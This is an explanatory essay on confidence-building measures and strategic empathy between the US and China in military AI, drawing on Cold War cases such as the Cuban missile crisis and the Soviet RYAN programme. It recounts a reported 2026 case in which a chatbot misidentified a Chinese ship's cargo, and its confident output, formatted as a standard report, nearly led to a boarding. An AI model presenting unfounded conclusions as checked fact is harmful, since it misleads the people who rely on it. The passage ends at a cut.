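# Confidence-building measures and strategic empathy between rival powers in military AI and other emerging technologies

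## What confidence-building measures and strategic empathy are

Confidence-building measures are steps, usually voluntary and non-binding, that a state takes to reduce a rival's uncertainty about its forces, plans or conduct. They do not limit weapons. Strategic empathy is the effort to understand how an adversary sees its own situation, its interests and the actions of the state studying it. It does not require agreement or sympathy. Both ideas took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced the risk that a misread exercise or a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Both have a new use now that armed forces are building AI into the work they rely on to judge such events. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents (the White House text uses the term "SI", for super intelligence). Lonergan (2026) argues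 in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the agreement is most usefully assessed as a confidence-building measure, with the Cold War record as a partial guide.

### Confidence-building measures

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, starts from the UN's definition of confidence-building measures as planned procedures to prevent fighting, keep it from escalating, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. A state can adopt such a measure alone, or two or more states can agree on it. The term entered diplomatic language at the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security, where 35 states adopted a first set of these measures.

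Arms control differs from confidence-building because it limits what a state may own or do, for example by capping its missiles or banning a certain weapon. The US-China arrangements of 2026 contain no such limits. Lonergan points out that they would not hold back either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they have no means of enforcement. Verification means checking, by satellite, inspector or instrument, whether a party is keeping a commitment. A confidence-building measure can work even where there is no limit to check. The distinction is less clear for inspections, which may look much the same whichever purpose they serve. An inspector who counts tanks against a treaty ceiling is verifying arms control, while one who checks that a military exercise matches the host's announcement is mainly there to reassure neighbouring states.

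Measures of this sort come in five main types:

- A line of communication lets leaders or commanders reach each other quickly, as the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 did.
- Rules of conduct set out how forces should behave when they meet, as in the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.
- Advance notice tells other states about a military activity before it starts, so that they do not take it for an attack; the Helsinki states adopted this for military manoeuvres.
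- Data exchange gives other states facts about forces, weapons or budgets on a regular schedule, as European governments began to do under the Vienna Document of 1990.
- Observation or inspection lets the other side look for itself, as when a Helsinki state invited foreign officers to watch its manoeuvres.

A 2013 report by a group of UN experts on outer space, which Puscas cites, sorts confidence-building measures by whether they deal with capabilities or behaviour. Data exchange mostly concerns capabilities, while hotlines, rules and advance notice concern behaviour. Visits can reveal something of both. The distinction will matter for AI because so much of the capability lies in software, and an officer visiting a parade ground can count vehicles but learn little about the program that steers them.

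These measures are voluntary, which makes them hard to enforce and check, but Puscas notes that this has at times encouraged states to take part and comply. The same paper lists the usual ways they go wrong: a government carries out only the convenient parts, uses the measure to deceive, or drops it after a change in domestic politics. The measures do not remove the causes of a conflict, but they can correct a false belief before someone acts on it if both sides have a strong reason to want that.

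### The security dilemma and the two ways to misread it

Uncertainty does more harm because a state usually cannot arm itself without alarming others, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) gives the standard account. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each provides for its own defence and, in doing so, tends to acquire the means to threaten others. Those others respond with arms and alliances of their own, and they come to see the first state as hostile. Two states that would both have settled for security can therefore end up less secure. Even good information about the present does not fully solve the problem, because a peaceful rival may turn aggressive later and no government can guarantee its own future conduct.

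The security dilemma varies in strength. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show when cooperation becomes more likely. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side brings little gain, mutual cooperation brings large benefits, mutual hostility does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Confidence-building measures act chiefly on that expectation and, to some extent, on the harm from being exploited. A state that receives three weeks' notice of an exercise has less to lose from trusting its neighbour than a state that finds out when the tanks move.

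The security dilemma is hard to manage because fear and ambition can produce the same conduct. A government may deploy missiles because it hopes to gain something or because it fears losing something. Jervis observes that if behaviour alone revealed the motive, states would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. Instead they have to guess, and they can guess wrong in two opposite directions. Jervis described both errors in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) summarises his argument.

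One error is to mistake a rival's fear for aggression. A state threatens or punishes a rival because it believes firmness will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry, and it expands its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first state concludes that it was too mild and adds more pressure. In this way, two countries with minor differences can escalate to a serious confrontation. Part of the cause is psychological. Leaders believe circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume the other side knows this, so they see its anger as unprovoked malice or a bluff.

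The opposite error is to mistake aggression for fear. A state makes concessions to reassure a rival that is probing for weakness. The rival infers that threats work and makes further demands. When the state finally warns that it will concede no more, the rival does not believe it, goes too far and starts a war. The MIT handout notes that this path requires two misperceptions, first by the state that concedes and later by the rival that dismisses its warning, while the spiral requires only one.

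Neither firmness nor reassurance is therefore better as a general rule. Sometimes either will work, and sometimes neither will, but the dangerous cases are those in which one helps and the other does harm. In those cases, a government has to judge whether its rival wants more than it declares and whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor. A rival that has forgotten or excused its own past aggression may respond to threats much as a frightened one would.

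Historians still find this judgement difficult, even with open archives. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Jervis reads later evidence as indicating that Stalin approved the invasion only because he was convinced the United States would not fight. Khrushchev's motives in the Cuban missile crisis look offensive or defensive depending on how far back they are traced. He seems to have wanted missiles in Cuba partly to press the Western powers over West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But Berlin mattered so much to him for defensive reasons, because he wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to prop up the East German state.

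Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but nothing available can make them safe. Each may need the larger army to feel secure, or one may feel threatened by the mere existence of the other's political system. Better information does not resolve this kind of dilemma, which limits what confidence-building measures and strategic empathy can achieve.

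### Strategic empathy

Ralph K. White, a psychologist who had worked for the US Information Agency, wrote about how to understand a rival correctly from the Vietnam War to the Gulf crisis of the early 1990s. He called this realistic empathy. *Using Empathy during a New Cold War* (Whitehead, 2017) reproduces his best-known statement of it, which begins: "Empathy is the great corrective for all forms of war-promoting misperception." White defined empathy as understanding what others think and feel. He distinguished it from sympathy, which is feeling with them and so taking their side, and therefore thought empathy was possible even in the middle of a bitter conflict. He also asked people to look honestly at their own side through the opponent's eyes, which is less comfortable. He conceded that the opponent's view is probably jaundiced, but thought it lacked the flattering bias in how a nation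 sees itself.

White's book *Fearful Warriors* (1984) applied the idea to the two superpowers. Miceli's (1985) review, also titled *Fearful Warriors*, describes two stages in the argument. White first used what he called "chessplayer's empathy", which means treating the adversary as a rational player and asking what it would gain or lose from each move. On that basis he judged a Soviet nuclear first strike or an invasion of Western Europe highly unlikely. But this approach could not explain the arms race, so he turned to psychology. He concluded that the root causes were fear and the distortions it produces, such as seeing the enemy as a monster and believing that one's own country is always right. Miceli noted that White knew far more about the American public than about the Soviet one, a weakness that has persisted in such work since.

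The historian Zachary Shore gave the idea its present name in *A Sense of the Enemy* (2014). PolicyEd summarises his meaning as an understanding of the ideology, emotions and aspirations that drive and constrain other actors. This adds constraints to White's account, since a rival's conduct depends on what it cannot do as well as on what it wants. Shore looks for evidence in moments when a rival departs from its usual behaviour. *Strategic Empathy* (Bidgood, Carlin and colleagues, 2023) adapts his approach to study Russian, North Korean and Iranian conduct with strategic weapons. It stresses that the method favours no particular policy. The findings can support coercion, cooperation or a mixture of the two.

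Claire Yorke, a scholar of emotion in international politics, takes a broader view of strategic empathy. Her review essay in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, "Is Empathy a Strategic Imperative?", presents empathy as hard work that requires strategists to face their own false assumptions and their country's hubris. She sees it as a way to change how states make strategy as well as a technique for beating opponents. In *On Strategic Empathy* (Abbe and Yorke, 2023), a conversation with the psychologist Allison Abbe, she extends it to allies and whole societies and asks how others experience one's own words and acts.

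Abbe and Yorke disagree about what to call this skill. Abbe prefers "perspective taking", the deliberate and mainly intellectual part of empathy, because it includes returning to one's own point of view and because officers accept the term more readily. Yorke keeps "empathy", arguing that reason and emotion cannot be separated in real judgements. Yorke's view seems better suited to understanding a rival's fears, since an analyst who ignores emotion will miss them. But Abbe's warning still applies, because an analyst who adopts the rival's view and never returns to their own is no longer much use to the government that asked for the analysis.

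George Kennan, the American diplomat who served in Moscow under Stalin, shows that strategic empathy requires neither sympathy nor concession. In his "Long Telegram" of 1946, he traced the Kremlin's view of the world to an old Russian sense of insecurity. According to Responsible Statecraft's *US strategists lost empathy, along with their wars* (2020), his understanding of Stalinism led him to absolute hostility towards the system. The policy he drew from that understanding was containment, or patient resistance to Soviet expansion. White, despite his emphasis on fear, likewise wanted to keep a small submarine-based nuclear deterrent while reducing tension by other means.

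Empathy can also help a state exploit a rival, since knowing what an adversary fears makes it easier to intimidate as well as to reassure. A call for papers from the International Society of Political Psychology (ISPP, 2025) mentions research on negotiators who use their insight to take advantage of the other side.

### Military uses of AI

Four military uses of AI are relevant here. The first is intelligence analysis, where software sorts images, signals and other data and flags what deserves attention. The second is decision support, where systems recommend targets or courses of action but a person formally decides. The third is autonomous vehicles and weapons, which carry out some functions, such as navigation or the search for a target, without a person directing each one. The fourth is nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning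 of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The consequences of failure vary greatly. Puscas contrasts a planning error, which may never affect the other side, with a drone that accidentally strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment.

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) add the more general worry that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until they have seen it in combat. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have since provided some of that experience, but they have not shown how the United States and China would interpret each other's systems in a crisis.

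### How the two tools fit together

Strategic empathy helps a state work out what its rival fears, so that it can choose a confidence-building measure that addresses that fear. Suppose one nuclear power starts using AI in the staff work around its nuclear forces. Its rival may fear that a machine could order a launch. A commitment to human control addresses that fear, and in November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. But the rival may instead fear that better image analysis will find its hidden missile launchers and make a first strike tempting. The same commitment would not ease that fear, because a human could order the strike. If the rival is worried about stray drones, a telephone line and advance notice would help more than any declaration on nuclear weapons.

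A state that understands its rival's doubts also needs to respond in a way that matters to the rival. *Decoding the Adversary* (Hinck and Cullen, 2024) illustrates this with the Carter administration's opening to China. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski both knew that Beijing feared Moscow. Vance spoke about the Soviet Union in measured terms and made no progress. Brzezinski succeeded after he called it a threat to global security and shared intelligence on Soviet missile sites. The story comes from Brzezinski's own memoir and may flatter him, but it still shows that the Chinese leaders responded to evidence that mattered to them.

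Misjudging a rival's motives does less harm when a state responds with a confidence-building measure than when it makes a concession. Jervis warns that conciliation endangers a state whose rival turns out to be aggressive. A government that has only opened a hotline or announced its military exercises still has all its forces to face such a rival. It may, however, have given the rival useful information, and the more a measure reveals, the more harm a misjudgment will do.

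## Choosing which danger to reduce

A government that wants to lower the risk of war with a rival first has to decide which event it is trying to prevent, because "AI risk" is too broad to design a measure around. Officials might use a telephone line to explain a stray drone, but the line would be useless if two air-defence systems exchanged fire within seconds. It helps to write out, step by step, how a conflict that neither side wanted could start, identify the fact that would make someone involved stop, and choose a measure that gets that fact to that person in time.

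The table lists five such chains. All are forms of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended or foresaw.

| Danger | Chain of events | Fact that would break the chain | Measure that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assessment passed on as fact | Software misreads the data, a report repeats the error without any sign of doubt, and commanders act on it | The rival is not doing what the report states | A domestic check of the sources, then a line of communication |
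| Accident with an autonomous vehicle | A drone strays or collides, and the other side takes this for an attack | Nobody ordered the act | A line of communication, and rules of conduct for uncrewed vehicles |
| Act whose intent the rival cannot tell | One side gathers or tests AI-equipped forces, and the other prepares for an attack | The purpose, size and end date of the activity | Advance notice and observation |
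| Decisions too fast for consultation | Automated systems respond to each other before leaders know of the first shot | The first act was limited, and the other side will pause | Rules of conduct that both sides adopt beforehand |
| AI in nuclear warning and command | A false warning, or fear of losing the means to retaliate, pushes leaders to launch | No attack is under way, and only a person can order a launch | A hotline, notice of missile tests, and declarations on human control |

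### Accidents, unclear intent and speed

When an autonomous vehicle strays or collides, the affected state has to work out whether anyone ordered it to. The owner may not know the cause until engineers recover the vehicle's logs, so an honest owner may at first be able to say little more than that nobody gave the order and that an inquiry has begun. An attacker could say the same, but the claim is more believable if the owner also pulls back its other vehicles nearby, which a state planning an attack would be reluctant to do. The absence of a crew can also favour restraint. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

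Unclear intent is a harder problem with AI than with older equipment because a software update can change what a fleet of drones can do without changing how it looks. A rival that sees the fleet gather near its coast cannot tell a navigation trial from a rehearsal for a strike. Advance notice gives the rival something to compare with what it observes. If the notice describes forty drones for three days, the rival gets some reassurance from counting forty that leave on the third day, whereas a count of two hundred shows that the notice was inaccurate.

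Speed raises a different difficulty. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, compares the danger to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Each program followed its own rules, but together they produced a result nobody had planned. Prices began to recover after the Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Rival armed forces have no authority above them that can stop both sides at once, and a hotline helps only after the first exchange of fire. They would have to build in the pause beforehand, for example by keeping automated weapons from returning fire in certain areas without a person's approval.

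Decision-support systems can cause a slower version of the same problem. They don't fire weapons, but they can recommend a target to a commander before the staff has time to question it. The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 began with this kind of software, although a person made every formal decision.

### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, broke the story of a false intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

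According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and called off the boarding. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

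The whole account rests on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. In the CNN excerpts reproduced by Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The false report, planned interception and late cancellation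 therefore seem fairly well supported. The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement, and it assumes that China would have answered a boarding with force.

Someone could have stopped the operation at each of five points:

1. The analyst received the chatbot's answer. A domestic check would have been enough here: reading the underlying intelligence on the manifest, or asking a specialist in weapons components whether it supported the answer.
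2. The analyst had AI write up the finding. A domestic rule could have required the report to mark which statements came from a chatbot and to point to the evidence for each.
3. Commanders received the report and treated it as accurate. A second analyst, working from the original data, could have had to confirm it before anyone used it to plan an operation.
4. Commanders began to plan the interception. Washington could have called Beijing, asked about the cargo and requested consent to an inspection.
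5. Aircraft took off and the boarding team got ready. A boarding rule could have required the force to radio the ship's master, ask for the cargo papers and obtain a fresh review of the intelligence before anyone went aboard.

The review that took place was a domestic check, but it came at the last of these points. If it had come perhaps an hour later, Americans might have been aboard a Chinese ship. The earlier checks would have taken some of an analyst's time and revealed nothing to China. Their absence seems to be a general problem. Schuler reports that CNN found different parts of the US military using different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

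A call to Beijing would have been less reliable than it sounds. If the ship had been carrying nuclear components with official approval, Chinese officials would have had good reason to deny it and to warn the crew, so a denial alone would have been weak evidence. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Beijing denied it, but Washington did not accept the denial. The dispute ended only when an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam found none of the chemicals. In 2026 the most useful result of a call would have been an offer to allow an inspection, because a government with something to hide would be less willing to make one. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence about a Chinese cargo can be false even when no chatbot is involved.

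A boarding rule has its own limits. To board a merchant ship on the high seas in peacetime, a warship generally needs the consent of the state whose flag the merchant ship flies, except in cases such as suspected piracy. The United States has agreements with several countries that speed up such requests; its 2004 agreement with Liberia allows two hours for an answer. A similar arrangement with China would have forced a pause and brought a Chinese official into the decision. But a country at war can claim a wider right to search neutral ships, and a commander who believes that nuclear parts are headed to an enemy will push to use it.

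The episode also shows a limit of the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. A state can report an AI error only after it has noticed one. American officials believed they had a smuggling problem until the late review, so they would not have known before then that there was an AI error to report.

China's armed forces could make the same mistake. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of the People's Liberation Army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to see what it wanted from AI in command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that Chinese military writers expect generative AI to improve intelligence analysis but also acknowledge its risks. It judges that the army and its suppliers are probably giving priority to models they have adapted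 for intelligence tasks. Such models may make fewer mistakes about cargo manifests than a general chatbot, but a report that looks authoritative can mislead a Chinese commander as easily as an American one. In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Feng quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who sees the danger as speed taking precedence over verification, a concern an American officer could share.

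### Who trusts a machine's advice

The analyst's failure to catch the error is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries whose AI industries differ in size.

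The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent. They compared how much people relied on each kind of adviser and measured the participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how the adviser was described also affected the results.

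For armed forces, the middle group is the most worrying. A short course that teaches thousands of analysts to use a chatbot could turn healthy doubt into unwarranted trust, unless it also shows them how the chatbot fails. This is an inference, since the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Professional analysts have training and colleagues who can correct them, but they also have deadlines and may have many more reports to write in wartime.

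Identifying an aircraft is also simpler than working with a chatbot, which gives reasons for its answers in fluent prose. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school that found people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The article also cites a Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence and confined them to their existing biases. If analysts already suspect a rival, such a chatbot may repeat their suspicion as if it were a finding.

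### Nuclear warning and command

In nuclear command and control, AI could interpret signals from satellites and radars, estimate whether an attack is under way, suggest responses or help carry an order to the forces. Public debate tends to concentrate on a machine that launches weapons by itself. The US-Chinese affirmation of human control does much less to prevent a launch based on false information from AI, because a human would still have made the decision.

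In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov drew on his idea of what the Americans would plausibly do, which the sensors did not measure.

Some simple arithmetic shows why that idea matters so much. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is

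(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, the figure rises only to about 9 per cent, so an officer who believes the alarm will still be wrong about nine times in ten. Now suppose a crisis in which leaders put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a thousand. The original system's alarm then points to an attack with a probability of about 91 per cent. The sensors are the same in both cases, and only the estimate of the rival's intentions has changed.

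The numbers are invented, but the relationship holds for any rare event. Better software helps by lowering the number of false alarms, but it cannot show leaders how likely their rival was to attack before the alarm, and an exaggerated fear of the rival can cancel the benefit. Developers also have no data from real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on and must rely on simulations, so its performance in a real crisis is partly a guess. An officer who has watched the system work perfectly for ten years may be less ready than Petrov to overrule it.

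AI can also threaten stability while working as intended. A state that fears AI will help a rival find its hidden launchers or submarines may plan to launch earlier or give lower-ranking commanders authority to fire, and either step makes an error more dangerous. Confidence-building measures can do little to ease this fear, because the rival can hardly prove that it is unable to find those forces. Hotlines and notice of missile tests can deal with a particular false alarm, but addressing the fear of a disarming strike probably requires limits on forces or changes to the forces themselves.

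### Whether AI could reduce misperception instead

Supporters of military AI argue that it can prevent mistakes of this kind by giving a state a clearer view of its rival, and so fewer false beliefs about it. Human analysts get tired, overlook documents and cling to first impressions, while software can search far more material than any staff could read. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, in the Iran war, AI tools sifted satellite and signals data far faster than people could and flagged possible targets for commanders.

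The American missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, gives this argument some support. According to a Los Angeles Times account summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the investigation found two central failures: a note from an intelligence analyst was missed, and systems did not exchange data. Many people at first suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Software that searched every database for the target's location might have found the note.

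In the ship case, by contrast, the software did combine public and classified sources, but it produced a false conclusion that neither the analyst nor the first commanders questioned. AI can therefore add errors by connecting information wrongly, as well as reduce those that come from failing to connect it. Which effect is larger depends on how people use it. An analyst who is shown a forgotten note by a chatbot can read it and make the judgement, but may be tempted to skip that step if the chatbot just states what a ship is carrying. The number of targets also matters, since a staff that has to review thousands may not have time to check any of them properly.

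Jervis's point that fear and ambition can produce the same conduct also applies to software, however much data it has. A more accurate count of a rival's missiles does not reveal why the rival built them. AI models can play the rival in wargames, but they may not play it correctly. The case for AI is therefore strongest for establishing physical facts, such as whether a missile has left its silo, and weakest for judging motives. On balance, AI could make unintended war less likely if armed forces spend the time it saves on checking. The American strategy of 2026 gives little reason to expect that they will, since speed is one of its main aims.

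### Which danger to take first

The danger with the worst outcome is not always the best one to reduce first. A nuclear war through false warning would do by far the most harm, and even a small reduction in its probability is worth considerable effort. But a case of false assessment has now been reported between the United States and China, and either country can start reducing that danger immediately, without the other's consent. Accidents with autonomous vehicles are also a promising place to start, because the information the rival needs is simple and existing naval and air arrangements offer a model. The speed of automated weapons is harder to address, since both sides must accept restrictions before they have seen an incident, and neither can easily check the other's software. This order may still change depending on what the rival fears most.

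Confidence-building measures do not stop a rival that has decided to attack, because it is not acting on a misunderstanding that a telephone call could correct. It may even use the measures as cover. Russia described part of its build-up around Ukraine in early 2022 as exercises and then invaded. Observation can still make surprise harder, and a refusal to admit observers can serve as a warning, but a state gives up a planned attack when it expects to fail or lose too much.

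Confidence-building measures and strategic empathy cannot address the danger of a deliberate bid for superiority, for a similar reason. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026, he said its purpose was to "ensure we lead in military AI", according to a CNN report quoted on Slashdot. A Chinese planner who concludes that the United States wants the stronger AI force would be right. More information about American plans could confirm the planner's worry or add detail to it. Relieving it would take a limit on what the two countries build, or enough confidence in Beijing that China's forces could survive an American lead.

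## Finding out what a rival fears

A government that lists the ways a war could start has to work out what its rival would do and why, and it usually guesses. Strategic empathy replaces those guesses with evidence. It works best as a written procedure, because leaders who rely on instinct cannot tell afterwards which of their assumptions failed. The six steps below combine Shore's and White's ideas with the experience of two Cold War crises.

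1. State the rival's account of its own conduct in words that its leaders would accept. If their ambassador would object to the wording, the analyst has written a criticism. The account may be false, but it shows what the leaders will want to be able to tell their own people.
2. List the pressures on those leaders at home, such as ambitious colleagues, worried generals, a weak economy or a public promise they cannot easily break.
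3. List one's own acts that could frighten them, including routine and secret ones, and describe each act using only what the rival can see of it.
4. Watch what the leaders do when an unexpected event breaks their routine.
5. Consult people who have dealt with the leaders in person, since experiments suggest that merely imagining another person's view is an unreliable way to learn it.
6. Write down what the reading predicts, and what the rival would do if the reading were wrong.

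The fourth step is Shore's main contribution. Routine behaviour is a poor guide to what drives or constrains a leader, because many different motives could explain it. A "pattern break" is an outside shock that forces leaders to respond, and their response reveals what they value most. Wilson's *Book review* quotes Shore's description of such events as "teachable moments".

Shore gave an example in an interview with the business magazine strategy+business. In 1919 troops under a British general shot hundreds of unarmed Indians at Amritsar. Gandhi studied how the British behaved afterwards and used that to predict how their government would react to non-violent protest. The government in London condemned the shooting and removed the general, which suggested that it could not easily go on killing peaceful protesters. But the House of Lords voted in the general's favour, so an observer could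 have drawn a darker conclusion. A historian who knows how the story ended can pick out the telling response more easily than someone living through it, which is one reason for the sixth step. Shore also says the method can work only on small groups, especially leadership groups, and not on whole societies.

### Thompson and Khrushchev in 1962

Llewellyn Thompson had been the American ambassador in Moscow until the summer of 1962 and had talked with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, many times. *The Kremlinologist* (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), written by his daughters, describes a career diplomat who advised four presidents. When President Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, Thompson was therefore the kind of person the fifth step calls for.

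Kennedy could not at first see why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba, and in recordings excerpted by the Los Angeles Times (1997), he asked his advisers for the reason. General Maxwell Taylor suggested that the missiles would make up for the weakness of the Soviet long-range force. Kennedy then asked how many American missiles were in Turkey, on the Soviet border, and was told about 15. Almost by accident, he had begun to list his own side's frightening acts. Another was the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in April 1961.

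Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House, with Thompson among the Americans present. According to the American record, reproduced in JFK: The Last Speech's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (2026), Gromyko read from a prepared text, saying that his government stood for peaceful coexistence and opposed states, big or small, interfering in each other's affairs. He described Soviet military help to Cuba as defensive and did not mention the missiles, which Kennedy already knew about. The account was deceptive, but it showed that Moscow would present itself as the protector of a small country, and so what kind of settlement it could describe as a success. On the same day, Thompson advised Kennedy to "make it as easy as possible for him to back down".

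The chance to do so came on 26 October, when Khrushchev sent a private letter. According to the editor's notes in the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, he vaguely proposed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade Cuba. The next morning a second, public letter arrived, in which he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American officials took this as an ominous hardening of his position. Kennedy thought much of the world would consider the exchange fair and doubted that Khrushchev would now settle for less.

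Thompson disagreed. He argued that it mattered to Khrushchev to be able to say "I saved Cuba; I stopped an invasion". Strange History (2012) credits Thompson with the line, although the transcript it prints attributes it to John McCone, the director of the CIA. Thompson spoke so quietly on the tapes that transcribers often could not make him out. Participants have disagreed about who first suggested answering the private letter and leaving the public one aside. History News Network reports that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, claimed the idea, while others credited Thompson or McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser.

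Kennedy followed the advice but hedged in case it was wrong. In his formal reply he accepted the terms of the first letter. That evening he sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, with a secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* records that Robert Kennedy offered the two letters as a basis for settlement and warned that some American generals were "itching for a fight". Khrushchev accepted the next day. The slow and confusing exchange of letters helped persuade both governments to set up a hotline in 1963.

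The secret promise makes it harder to judge Thompson's reading of Khrushchev, because Khrushchev received more than Thompson thought he needed. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, concluded that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before he learned of the promise. If so, Thompson was right about the minimum Khrushchev would accept. He was also right that a leader in a weak position still needed a story to tell at home, which a count of missiles could not have shown.

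### The Soviet search for signs of attack

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a programme to find out whether the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise first strike. It was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The most detailed American study of the programme is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers who reviewed secret files and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials.

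According to the Board, RYAN included a computer model with about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and measured Soviet strength against it. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and preferred 70. They regarded anything under 40 as dangerous inferiority, and by 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. The KGB officers who assessed American strategy assumed that the United States might attack if it had decisive superiority, and the model could not test that assumption.

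Soviet intelligence officers abroad also watched for signs of preparation for war, including late-night activity in government buildings, blood drives, the movement of money and the mass slaughter of livestock. From February 1983 the KGB station in London had to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing. Its political officers did not believe an attack was near, but they sent what Moscow asked for. One forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. The Board describes a cycle in which the leaders' worry produced more reports, which increased their worry.

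The blood-donor report shows what was wrong with the method. A sign is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than in ordinary times. Suppose that blood drives take place in 90 per cent of ordinary weeks and would take place in 95 per cent of weeks before an attack. Seeing one should then multiply the odds of an attack by

0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

which is almost no change. But suppose thirty such signs appear together for some innocent reason, such as the season for military exercises, and an analyst counts each as separate evidence. The odds then rise about fivefold. The figures are invented, but the error is easy to make with any system that adds up indicators, and more data makes it worse if the signs share a cause.

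RYAN only superficially resembled strategic empathy. Soviet intelligence put great effort into tracking what the Americans were doing but assumed it already knew why. Officers who doubted the danger lived in the rival's capitals and read its newspapers, but they had little way to influence the assessment.

### The exercise of November 1983

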